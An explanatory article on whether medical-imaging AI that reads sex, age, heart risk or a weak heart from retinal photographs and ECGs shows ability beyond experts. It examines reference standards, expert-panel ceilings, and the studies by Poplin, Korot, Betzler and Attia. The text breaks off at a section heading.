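# AI that reads from medical images what doctors cannot, as evidence of ability beyond experts

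## Images, labels and four meanings of "better than experts"

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can read facts about a patient from a medical image that doctors do not read from it. The best-known example is the patient's sex. Ophthalmologists (eye doctors) cannot tell it from a photograph of the back of the eye, but a neural network trained on many such photographs usually can. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network that reached 0.97 at this task on a scale (the AUC, explained below) where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists a male and a female eye side by side. Before any teaching, the doctors picked the male one 51.6% of the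 time, no better than chance.

Doctors have had little reason to learn this skill, since the patient's sex is in the chart. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, who built a similar network, write in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) that the task "has no inherent clinical utility". The result matters more because anyone with the patients' records can check it, without asking an ophthalmologist whether the network was right. Records can also confirm a patient's age, a weakly pumping heart already found by ultrasound, or a heart attack three years after the photograph.

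Many other tasks have no recorded answer, and for those, the best available check on an AI system is an expert's opinion. Is success on tasks with a recorded answer evidence that ways of supervising AI will work on tasks without one? That depends first on what people mean by "better than experts", which has at least four meanings.

### The images, and how a network learns from them

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil using a low-power microscope with a camera and a flash. It shows the retina (the eye's light-sensitive layer) and its blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and the macula (the small region that gives sharp central vision). Clinics take these photographs mostly to look for eye disease, such as retinal damage from diabetes. They can also show a few signs of problems elsewhere in the body. High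 blood pressure can leave visible marks on the retina, and specks of cholesterol can lodge in its vessels. It is therefore not very surprising that the photographs contain some information about the heart. Ophthalmologists were much more surprised that they also contain information about the patient's sex.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It combines the signals of millions of heart muscle cells into a set of wavy lines, in which clinicians learn to spot named features. A raised ST segment, the stretch just after the main spike, suggests a heart attack in progress, and an altered T wave, the bump that follows, can suggest an abnormal potassium level. Attia, Harmon and colleagues, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram*, point out that a change has to be large before it alters a named feature enough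 for a diagnosis. A network works from the raw voltages and does not need the named features. A ten-second recording with the usual 12 leads (12 electrical views of the heart), at 500 readings a second, contains 60,000 numbers. An ECG is a graph rather than a picture, but a network receives both as grids of numbers.

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the beating heart. Clinicians use it to measure the ejection fraction (EF), the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps out with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and pumps out 72, the EF is 60%. If it pumps out only 36, the EF is 30%, which means the heart is pumping weakly. Clinicians do not normally read the EF from an ECG.

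Researchers train a network in much the same way for either kind of image. They pair each image with a label, which is the answer for that patient, such as "female", 62 years, or an EF of 30%. The network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, 22 million of them in the design that Poplin and colleagues used, which start at random values. The network turns an image into an answer. A program compares that answer with the label, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error on that image, and goes on to the next one. Researchers stop when performance on a small separate set of images no longer improves, because after that point a network tends to memorise its examples. Then they score it on patients whose images were not used in training.

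Nobody tells the network what a male retina looks like. Someone has to supply the correct label for each image, but nobody has to know how to work out that label from the image. Changing the labels from sex to age trains the network to predict age from the same photographs. Attia and colleagues conclude that such networks can learn tasks that people do not know how to do, which gives them what look like "super-human abilities". Two of these researchers co-invented ECG algorithms that companies have licensed, so they have an interest in describing the networks this way.

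### Measures of performance

Five measures recur in this field. The patients in these examples are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the patients with a condition whom the model flags | 100 patients have a weak heart and the model flags 80 of them: 80% |
| Specificity | Share of the patients without the condition whom the model clears | 900 patients have a normal heart and the model clears 810 of them: 90% |
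| AUC | Chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it | Sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, healthy ones 0.6 and 0.2; the sick patient is ahead in 5 of the 6 possible pairs: 0.83 |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the miss, in the units of the thing predicted | True ages 50, 60 and 70, predictions 52, 57 and 74; the misses are 2, 3 and 4 years: 3 years |
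| R-squared | Share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for | For the same three people the squared misses add up to 29 and the squared distances from the average age to 200: 1 − 29/200, or about 0.86 |

Most networks that answer a yes-or-no question produce a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the number counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) takes in every possible threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models. An AUC of 0.97 means that if the model scores one man's eye and one woman's eye, the man's gets the higher "male" score in 97 pairs out of 100, not that the model is right 97% of the time. Showing a doctor two such eyes side by side and asking which is the man's is much the same test.

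Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when a condition is rare. If 1% of patients have it, a model that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. An average error in years can also mislead without a baseline. Guessing 60 for all three people in the table would miss by 6.7 years on average, so the model's error of 3 years is good by comparison. In a group aged 58 to 62, the same guess would miss by at most 2 years, and a model with an average error of 3 years would be worse than that guess. R-squared has a baseline built in, since guessing the average for everyone scores zero.

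### Where the labels come from

Scoring needs a reference standard, which is whatever the scorer treats as the right answer. A hard label comes from something other than an expert's reading of the image, such as a birth date, another instrument's measurement or a later event. An expert label records what one expert or a panel judged the image to show. Whether a label is hard depends on which image the network reads. A cardiologist uses some judgement when she works out an EF from an ultrasound film, but her number is a hard label for a network that reads ECGs, because she did not look at the ECG.

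Labels come in roughly five kinds, and recorded facts such as age and sex are the most reliable, but even these can be wrong or imprecise. Korot and colleagues took their photographs and labels from UK Biobank, a study that recruited 500,000 British volunteers from 2006 onwards. Its entry for sex came from a central registry, but some participants had changed it themselves. In one of the test photographs, the recorded sex differed from the genetic sex, and the network's answer was counted as an error although it matched the genetic sex. Poplin and colleagues had only the year of birth for the UK Biobank patients, so the ages they used could be off by almost a year.

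Labels measured by another instrument, such as the EF from an echocardiogram, blood pressure from a cuff or sugar level from a blood sample, are a little less exact. Instruments have errors, and the quantity being measured changes. Blood pressure varies during the day, so a network that read a person's typical pressure perfectly would still miss the recorded figure by some margin.

Later events, such as a heart attack or a death within five years, matter most in medicine. When they are used as labels, no person or machine could predict them perfectly from the image, because chance and treatment both affect what happens after it is taken. A patient with badly diseased arteries may take her tablets, never have a heart attack, and be counted as a healthy case. The labels also depend on someone noticing the event and recording it.

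A score computed from other variables is the output of a formula, though it looks like a measurement. Heart-risk calculators such as SCORE in Europe or the Framingham equations combine some of age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, weight, blood sugar and cholesterol into a probability of a heart attack or similar event. A network that matches the calculator has learned to predict the formula's output, which may or may not agree with what later happens to the patient. Such a label counts as hard because nobody read the image to produce it, but it does not record whether the patient had the event.

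The last kind of label is expert judgement, which for many tasks is the only one available, and experts disagree. In the Korot study, two retina specialists judged whether each photograph was clear enough to use and discussed their disagreements in person, but they could not agree on 122 photographs. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), one radiologist and two radiologists in training graded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. A public repository had already labelled 25 of them as showing arthritis and 25 as not. The new panel placed 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade in between. Its members also agreed little with one another. Before they conferred, their agreement on the five-grade scale was 0.18, where 0 is what chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect. It would be hard to argue from this that the new panel was right and the repository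 wrong, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim it.

### The ceiling that a panel sets

Suppose a panel of doctors and a model both classify ten patients, from one image each, as having a certain disease or not. Later, a definitive test that does not use the images shows whether each patient has the disease.

| Case | Panel | Model | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |
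| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | yes | yes |
| 9 | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no |
| Right answers, panel as standard | 10 | 6 | |
| Right answers, test as standard | 7 | 9 | |

With the panel as the reference standard, the panel scores ten out of ten because it is being compared with itself, and the model scores six. With the later test as the standard, the model scores nine and the panel seven. The two rows of scores differ only because the standard changed. Ten cases would be far too few to prove anything in real life.

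On the six cases where the panel and the model agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases cannot separate them. The comparison depends on the four cases where they differ, numbers 3, 6, 8 and 9. Each is a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of the two is right each time, and the model must be right on at least three of the four to beat the panel. A scorer who uses the panel's answers as the truth counts the panel as right on all four. However good the model is, it can then at best tie with the panel, and only by repeating the panel's mistakes.

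Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, did the same calculation on real data, though for text rather than images. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, includes 5,105 cases in which the language model GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer to a health question was factually accurate. All three gave the same verdict in 66.2% of them. The dataset has no ground truth apart from the clinicians' opinions, so Kaul and Khurshid asked which true labels would be compatible with these verdicts. Under one set of labels, the model is right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians about 88%. Under another, the model is always right and the clinicians are right 78.5% of the time. High agreement with clinicians is compatible with both possibilities and with everything between them.

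More refined measures of agreement have the same limit. The metrics in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compare an algorithm's agreement with doctors to the doctors' agreement with one another. A ratio above 1 means that the algorithm is closer to the average expert than the experts are to each other. This is a sensible way to test whether a model performs like an expert, but a model would score lower for being right where all the experts were wrong.

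A panel standard can still support a more modest claim. If Dr Jones matches the panel in 80% of cases and the model in 90%, the model has outdone Dr Jones, provided that the panel is usually right, and panels do tend to be more accurate than their average member. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, turned this intuition into a theorem that needs no outside truth at all, only rates of agreement. Their argument has two halves:

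- Two people who label the same images must agree whenever both are right. If one person's being right never makes the other less likely to be right, two people who are each right with probability *p* agree at least *p*² of the time. So in a large pool where pairs agree 64% of the time, the average member can be right at most 80% of the time, since 0.8² = 0.64.
- The rate at which the model matches the pool's majority answer is a floor under the model's own accuracy. A model that matches the majority 85% of the time is right at least 85% of the time, and so beats the average member.

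The second half assumes that, where the majority is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than it repeats the majority's error. For a yes-or-no question, this means that the model is right on more than half of the panel's mistakes. A model trained on the panel's own labels may well have learned the mistakes too, and then the lower bound is no longer guaranteed. Even when the assumption holds, the certificate of Xu and colleagues covers only the panel's average member and leaves open whether the model beats the panel's pooled answer.

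One could use a better panel as the standard. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), senior physicians rediagnosed the 20 hospital cases on which language models and expert panels had disagreed most. Judged against the new diagnoses, most of the models did better than the original panels. Twenty cases picked for disagreement are weak evidence about the models in general, but they do show that a panel's errors can be mistaken for a model's. However, the senior physicians are now the standard, so no model can beat them in this comparison.

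A hard label removes this advantage, because neither the model nor the panel wrote the answers. The label need not be flawless. If the record is wrong in a random 10% of cases, a model that is truly right 90% of the time will score 82%, and a panel that is truly right 70% of the time will score 66%. The gap narrows, but the model still ranks first. When the panel's own answers are the standard, every error in the standard favours the panel. The ranking is safe here because the record's errors are random. If they correlate with something visible in the image, such as the hospital's type of camera, a model can gain marks by predicting them.

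Some tasks have no hard label, so expert judgement is the only standard available and the ceiling remains.

### Claims A to D

With a hard label, researchers can compare a model with doctors fairly, but the claim that an AI system is better than experts at reading an image can still mean any of four things. The following sections examine each in turn.

Claim A is that the model reads something from an image that experts do not try to read. The standard example is predicting a patient's sex from a fundus photograph. To support the claim, researchers need an objective label, patients whom the network did not train on, and a result clearly better than guessing. They do not need to test any doctors, so A takes the least work to establish of the four claims and is the easiest to overstate.

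Claim B is that the model beats experts at a reading they do attempt, such as finding diabetic damage in the same photograph or an abnormal rhythm in an ECG. Testing this claim requires doctors to read the same images as the model, and the reference standard must not come from those doctors or from people who judge as they do. The ceiling in the ten-case table is mainly a problem for claim B.

Claim C is that the model extracts what people cannot extract even after training. Because this claim is about the limits of human perception, testing doctors who haven't been trained in the task cannot establish it. Similarly, a person who fails a Portuguese exam without having studied the language doesn't show that Portuguese is beyond human ability. Testing the claim requires teaching people the task, with feedback, and then measuring how close they come to the model. Even if they fail, some doubt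 remains, since a longer or better course might have worked.

Claim D is that the model's output improves on predictions made from everything the clinician already knows, including the patient's age, sex, blood pressure and history. Suppose a risk formula built from the chart predicts heart attacks with an AUC of 0.75, and a network that sees only the photograph also gets 0.75. If combining them still gives 0.75, the network has only recovered information the doctor already had. If combining them gives 0.80, the photograph contained new information.

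None of these claims follows from claim A. A network that can tell a man's retina from a woman's satisfies A but not D, because the patient's chart already gives their sex. Claim D can also be true while C is false. For example, a model might add useful information by measuring vessel widths, which anyone with a ruler and enough time could have done.

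## Age, sex and heart risk from photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues at Google produced the best-known results in this field. Heart-risk calculators require patient data that are often missing. The researchers cite an American heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had enough data to calculate a ten-year risk, mostly because cholesterol values, which require a blood sample, were missing. A retinal photograph is quick and cheap and requires no needle. They therefore trained networks to predict the calculators' inputs from the photograph alone, and then to predict heart attacks and similar events directly.

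### What the Google study found

The researchers trained their networks on almost 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients in two collections. UK Biobank supplied 48,101 of the patients, volunteers aged 40 to 69. About 90% of them were white, most did not have diabetes, and the study used a single model of camera. The other 236,234 came from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. Most of these patients had diabetes, more than half were Hispanic, and the clinics used several makes of camera. The researchers trained one kind of network to predict yes-or-no facts and another to predict quantities, and averaged the outputs of ten networks. They then tested the result on 12,026 other UK Biobank volunteers and 999 other EyePACS patients.

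There was no previous best result for these tasks, so the baseline for quantities was the error from guessing the average, and the baseline for yes-or-no facts was an AUC of 0.5.

| Predicted from the photograph | Network | Baseline | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age, EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
| Sex, either collection | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 | |
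| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 | |
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (the lower figure) | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

The network predicts age and sex far better than the other factors. Using the photograph cuts the error in estimating age by more than half. The error is slightly larger in the EyePACS patients, but their ages are more spread out, so the network accounts for a larger share of the variation among them.

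The network predicted blood pressure only moderately well. The abstract gives its average error as 11.23 mmHg, slightly below the figure in the results table, compared with 14.57 mmHg from guessing the average. Predictions rose with true pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the network underestimated the pressure of the patients who most needed treatment. For body mass index and HbA1c, it did little better than guessing the average.

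Peng (2018) writes in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Google's own account of the work, that the algorithm could tell a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's "71% of the time". That figure is an AUC, so it is the chance that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen smoker above a randomly chosen non-smoker, not the share of patients it classifies correctly.

The networks could also infer a patient's ethnicity. Their agreement with the record, corrected for chance, was 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.75 in EyePACS.

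Poplin and colleagues took the similar results in two very different populations as a sign that the predictions would hold elsewhere. The similarity is evidence against the sex result coming from a quirk of one camera. However, the networks had trained on other patients from the same two collections, so neither test set was external.

### What the heat maps highlighted

Poplin and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the photograph the predictions depended on. They used soft attention, in which a network calculates a weight for each part of the image, and parts with larger weights contribute more to the answer. The weights formed a 73 by 73 grid, according to the supplement to the journal version, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018). The grid can be enlarged and laid over the photograph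 as a heat map.

Three ophthalmologists then looked at 100 heat maps for each prediction, shuffled together, and ticked the features they saw highlighted. They did not know which prediction each map was for. The table gives the share of maps on which they agreed that a feature was highlighted. "Nonspecific" covers maps highlighted evenly or only around the circular edge of the photograph.

| Prediction | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific |
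|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoker | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Systolic pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |
| HbA1c | 78% | 32% | 46% |

It makes sense that vessels matter for blood pressure, but Peng went too far in writing that the maps had "opened the 'black box'". The maps came from separate, smaller networks, which were less accurate than the ones behind the main results. A map also shows which part of the image a network relied on, but not which property of that part it used. If a map highlights the optic disc when a network predicts sex, the relevant property might be the disc's size, colour or tilt, or the path of the vessels leaving it.

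The blood pressure results are another reason for caution. Systolic and diastolic pressure tend to rise and fall together, and the networks predicted them about equally well. Yet the maps highlighted the vessels in 98% of cases for systolic pressure and 29% for diastolic. It is hard to believe that the vessels hold the information about systolic pressure while the information about diastolic pressure has no particular location.

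A stronger test is to remove a structure from the photographs and see whether the predictions get worse. Later researchers did something close to this for predictions of sex.

### Repeating the sex result

Korot and colleagues, who are eye doctors, trained their network without writing any code. They uploaded 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to an automated Google service, which chose the network's design and settings. The AUC was 0.93 in each of two training runs. Because Poplin and colleagues had used the same collection, this confirmed that other people could get the result with other tools, but gave little evidence that it would hold for other patients.

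The network's accuracy at identifying sex fell from 86.5% on the UK Biobank test group to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different camera. Always answering "female" would have scored 54% on the Moorfields photographs. Most of the loss came from the 108 photographs that showed disease at or near the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the macula. The network was right on 69.4% of those and on 85.4% of the other 144. The Moorfields patients were older on average than the UK Biobank test group, but age made no difference to whether the network was right.

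Korot and colleagues suggest that the fovea carries some of the information about sex, which may be true. It is also possible that the network would have done worse on any unfamiliar picture, since UK Biobank volunteers are mostly healthy and it had seen few diseased eyes in training. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also ran the network on 714 UK Biobank photographs they had set aside as too poor to grade, and it was still right 77.0% of the time. They think it picked up faint differences in brightness that a person could not see. The result would be the same if part of the cue came from something other than the anatomy, such as how the photograph was taken.

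Their other predictions were less successful. The service could not predict a number, so they sorted ages into bands, and the resulting network failed to predict age at all. Other networks read age very accurately from the same collection, so the failure must lie with the tool, which shows that a failed network is weak evidence that the information is missing from the image. For smoking, their network reached 0.64, against the 0.71 that Poplin and colleagues had reported.

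The best test of sex prediction in a different population comes from Singapore. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 Malay, Chinese and Indian adults, with sex taken from their national identity cards. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.87 from single photographs and 0.94 from all of a person's photographs combined. It did better on people under 65 (0.96) than on older people (0.90), and slightly worse on Indian participants than on the other two groups. The paper also cites similar findings from Qatar and South Korea.

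For people under 65, the AUC was 0.91 for photographs centred on the optic disc, 0.89 for those centred on the macula and 0.85 for those of the outer retina. Some photographs of the outer retina, 649 of the 6,723 in the test set, did not include the disc, and on these the AUC fell to 0.69.

This is better evidence than a heat map that the disc matters, because here the disc was missing. It still leaves some doubt, because nine in ten of the outer-retina photographs included the disc, and a network trained on such a mixture will learn to rely on it. A network trained only on photographs without the disc might have learned to use something else. The result of 0.69 is also well above chance, so there is some information about sex elsewhere in the retina.

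### Where the ability comes from

The studies used very different numbers of training photographs, and their results for sex rise with that number.

| Study | Training photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and colleagues | about 2,500 | up to 0.72 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |

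The comparison is rough, because the patients, cameras and network designs all differ. In the smallest study, *Learning from small data*, Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) took a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and adjusted it on retinal photographs from Vancouver General Hospital and a public collection. They call the result "a mere 25% decrease in performance" from the Google figure, for a nearly thousandfold cut in data. That understates the gap, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their 0.72 is less than half as far above chance as Google's 0.97.

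Even so, a few thousand labelled examples were enough to learn something that ophthalmologists had not noticed. Berk and colleagues also found that networks trained on the Vancouver photographs worked reasonably well on the public ones. An ophthalmologist on the team had removed the poor photographs from one version of the public collection. The smaller training set may have hurt performance, but networks trained on it did better on photographs from elsewhere. Members of the same group later tried to teach doctors the signs.

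People can measure part of the signal by hand. In a Japanese study described by Korot and colleagues, Yamashita and colleagues measured features such as the angles of the retinal vessels and entered them into a simple statistical formula. The formula reached 0.78, though with only 111 photographs of young adults.

Nobody has trained general-purpose AI models specifically to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LMOD+*, tested 24 models that accept both images and text on 32,633 eye images, without giving them any examples. The tasks included predicting the patient's age and sex, as a check for bias. The models did badly overall. The best reached about 58% accuracy at screening for disease. Qin and colleagues describe results as often close to random on harder tasks, such as grading how far a disease has advanced.

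Models that struggle to detect visible disease seem unlikely to read sex from the same photographs, though the two skills need not go together. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the networks that succeed were all trained on thousands of photographs labelled with the right answer, and results were better with more of them. This suggests that the ability comes from training on labelled photographs, not from general skill at interpreting images.

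### Retinal age and the age gap

A patient's age and sex are already in the medical record, so researchers became interested in the errors of the age predictions. If a network predicts an age of 64 from a photograph of a 60-year-old's retina, that person's body may have aged faster than usual. The predicted age minus the actual age, here +4 years, is called the retinal age gap.

The gap between the age a network predicts from a retinal photograph and the person's calendar age is a prediction error, and it is useful only if it partly reflects real differences between retinas. It combines at least two things, a real difference between this retina and the typical retina of that age, and noise from the photograph and the network. A network that predicted calendar age perfectly would give everyone a gap of zero, which would contain no information. Nobody can check the gap directly because no record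 exists of a retina's true biological age. Researchers can only test whether it is associated with things that are on record, such as disease and death.

Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, took RETFound, a network already trained on unlabeled retinal images, and trained it further to predict age using photographs from 71,343 UK Biobank participants. They split the participants into five groups and trained five networks, each on four of the groups, so that every prediction came from a network that had not seen that person. The average error was 2.99 years with a single photograph per person and 2.85 years after averaging across all of a person's photographs, which removed some of the noise.

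Before using the gaps between predicted and actual age, the researchers had to correct a bias. Age predictors tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's, because when a photograph is ambiguous, the guess with the smallest expected error lies closer to the average age. Without a correction, older people would tend to have negative gaps, and since they are also sicker, a young-looking retina could seem to be associated with disease. The researchers removed the part of the error that rises or falls with age, so that the gap has no overall relationship with actual age.

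The corrected gap was larger in people who had smoked more, had higher blood sugar or had slower reactions. In people followed over time, it predicted death from any cause, heart disease, stroke, dementia and cancer, after allowing for the usual cardiovascular risk factors. So in this case the photograph seems to add information to the chart, as claim D requires.

The effects are small, however. A gap larger by one standard deviation (about 3.7 years) was associated with a 3% to 20% higher rate of death or disease, depending on the outcome. Blood markers and similar measurements shifted by at most 0.09 of a standard deviation. In a group of 71,343 people, even slight effects are statistically significant, but that doesn't make the gap useful for advising one patient.

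The team also searched the participants' DNA for variants that are more common in people with larger gaps. They found genes related to longevity, metabolism, degeneration of the nervous system and eye diseases of old age. Random noise would not be associated with particular genes, so at least part of the gap must reflect something about the person, though not all of it need be ageing. Men's retinas looked 0.28 years younger than women's, but adjusting for height, which is related to eye size, reduced the difference to 0.16 years. Some of the apparent difference in ageing was therefore probably due to men's larger eyes.

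The gap also shifts between populations. When Trofimova and colleagues applied their networks to Dutch participants in the Rotterdam Study, the average error rose to 3.35 years, and the networks underestimated age by almost two years on average. A Dutch patient with a gap of zero would therefore have an older-looking retina than most Dutch people of the same age.

A Japanese study had a similar problem. HealthDay's *AI Model of Retinal Age Can Predict Clinical Aging* (2026) describes a model by Ninomiya and colleagues at Tohoku University, trained on 50,595 photographs from adults without disease. Its average error was 2.78 years on people similar to those in the training data and 3.39 years in an outside group of 135 eyes. In another outside group, of 4,992 eyes, the error was 8.63 years, which is larger than the error from guessing the average age for everyone in UK Biobank.

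Among 8,467 other people, the gap was larger in those with diabetes, heart disease or a past stroke. The model also used HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, which may explain part of the link with diabetes. These people already had their diseases when the photographs were taken, so the result does not show whether the gap can predict disease. According to HealthDay's *Eye Photos Might Offer Early Warning Of Chronic Health Problems* (2026), the team plans to follow more than 10,000 people for three years to find out.

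It is also unclear which part of the retina shows age best. The Google heat maps for age highlighted the blood vessels 95% of the time. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Fusing Neurostructural and Vascular Ageing for Retinal Age Prediction*, used scans instead of photographs to study the retina's layers and vessels separately. Predicting age from cross-sectional scans of the layers gave an average error of 4.07 years, compared with 7.37 from scans of the vessels and 4.02 from both combined. The study had only 504 participants, 76 of them in the test group, and vessel scans are more prone to flaws. Still, the results are a reason not to conclude from a heat map that age shows mainly in the vessels.

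### Heart risk

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether a person would have a recorded heart attack or similar major event within five years. This was difficult because few such events had happened. UK Biobank had recorded 631, and the test group contained only 105 after the researchers excluded people with earlier heart trouble.

| Used to predict a major event within five years | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
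|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Systolic pressure alone | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Photograph alone | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Age, sex, smoking, systolic pressure and body mass index | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| The same five facts plus the photograph | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |
| SCORE, the European risk calculator | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| SCORE plus the photograph | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |

The photograph alone did about as well as SCORE, the comparison the paper emphasises. For claim D the last two rows matter more. Adding the photograph to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72, and adding it to five facts from the chart raised the AUC by 0.01. The photograph also did only slightly better than the patient's age, which a network can estimate from the photograph to within about three years.

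With only 105 events, the confidence intervals (the ranges in which the true values plausibly lie) are wide, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few hundredths. SCORE was also at a disadvantage, because it was designed to predict death from heart disease over ten years and the team had no cholesterol measurements for these volunteers. Poplin and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and call the result preliminary.

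According to MDedge's *Retinal imaging can predict cardiovascular mortality*, adding direct measurements of the retinal vessels to the Framingham calculator also made only a marginal difference in predicting strokes and heart attacks. But a simpler score that combined the vessel measurements with age, sex, smoking and medical history did about as well as Framingham. The retina may therefore be more useful as a substitute for a blood test than as a source of new information.

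Companies now sell AI that estimates heart risk from photographs of the retina. Toku makes one such system, called CLAiR. Its chief health officer, Michael McConnell, is a Stanford physician and a co-author of the Google study. He led a Toku-funded trial of CLAiR in 874 people aged 40 to 75 at ten American clinics. The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) reports that CLAiR had a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 86.2% for finding people at elevated risk of heart disease.

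The trial measured how well CLAiR reproduces the result of a standard risk calculator. At the same visit as the photograph, the researchers recorded each person's age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol and entered them into the calculator. Anyone whose calculated ten-year risk was 7.5% or more, the usual threshold for considering cholesterol-lowering drugs, counted as a positive case. The researchers did not follow anyone to see who had a heart attack, so the figures do not mean that CLAiR predicted 91% of heart attacks.

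The trial's registration, which TrialX's *CLAiR Pivotal Study* (2026) reproduces, describes a model that uses retinal photographs and "limited demographic data". If that data includes age and sex, CLAiR receives two of the calculator's inputs directly. The calculated risk rises steeply with age, so a rule based on age and sex alone would probably match the calculator quite often. The College's announcement gives no figure for such a rule, so it is hard to tell how much the photograph contributed.

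Using a formula as the standard, like using a panel of doctors, prevents a trial from showing that the AI is better than the standard. If CLAiR detects damaged vessels in a woman whose calculated risk is low, the trial counts the result as a false alarm, even if she has a heart attack six years later.

McConnell presents CLAiR as a way to find people who have never had a standard cardiovascular risk evaluation. He says it "would not replace" that evaluation, and he does not claim that it is better than the calculator. Matching the formula is a reasonable goal for this purpose, since many of these people would otherwise have no assessment.

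Other products have gone through similar tests. *Cardiovascular disease risk assessment using a deep learning based retinal biomarker* (Yi, 2023) also used calculators, in this case three, to define its intermediate-risk and high-risk groups. In November 2026 Mediwhale (2026), a company in Seoul, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its retinal software for assessing heart risk. *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) describes the software as the first retinal AI tool cleared in the United States for predicting ten-year risk.

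Following the CLAiR participants for ten years would begin to show whether the photograph or the formula better predicts heart attacks and strokes. At the reported rates, the two disagreed on roughly 110 of the 874 people. Only a few of those 110 are likely to have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, so a convincing answer would need a much larger trial.

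## Low ejection fraction from the electrocardiogram

The CLAiR trial compared its network with a formula. ECG researchers have a firmer standard for one serious condition, a weakly pumping heart, because hospitals have both echocardiograms and ECGs for many patients.

A weak left ventricle may cause no symptoms at first. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 3–6% of the general population have the condition without symptoms. Doctors can treat it once they find it, but they have no cheap test for it in the clinic. An echocardiogram would find it but takes more staff time and money than an ECG.

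### The Mayo Clinic study

The researchers worked at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They paired ECGs from 44,959 patients with the EF from each patient's echocardiogram. The German review *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis* gives the gap between the two tests as no more than 14 days. The researchers labelled each ECG "yes" if the EF was 35% or less and "no" if it was higher. The ECG was the network's only input.

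*External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network processes a recording. A program cuts the ten-second recording into two-second pieces that overlap by one second. Six layers of filters pass along each of the 12 leads separately and respond to shapes in the wave. A seventh layer combines the leads, and further layers turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.256 or more counts as positive, a threshold the researchers had set using data from Mayo patients.

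The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on 52,870 other Mayo patients, with a sensitivity of 86.3% and specificity of 85.7%. This supports claim A. No cardiologist read the same recordings, so the study does not test claim B. Mayo funded the work, but it has licensed the technology to Eko, which makes digital stethoscopes. Four of the researchers may also benefit financially.

### Alarms among 1,000 people

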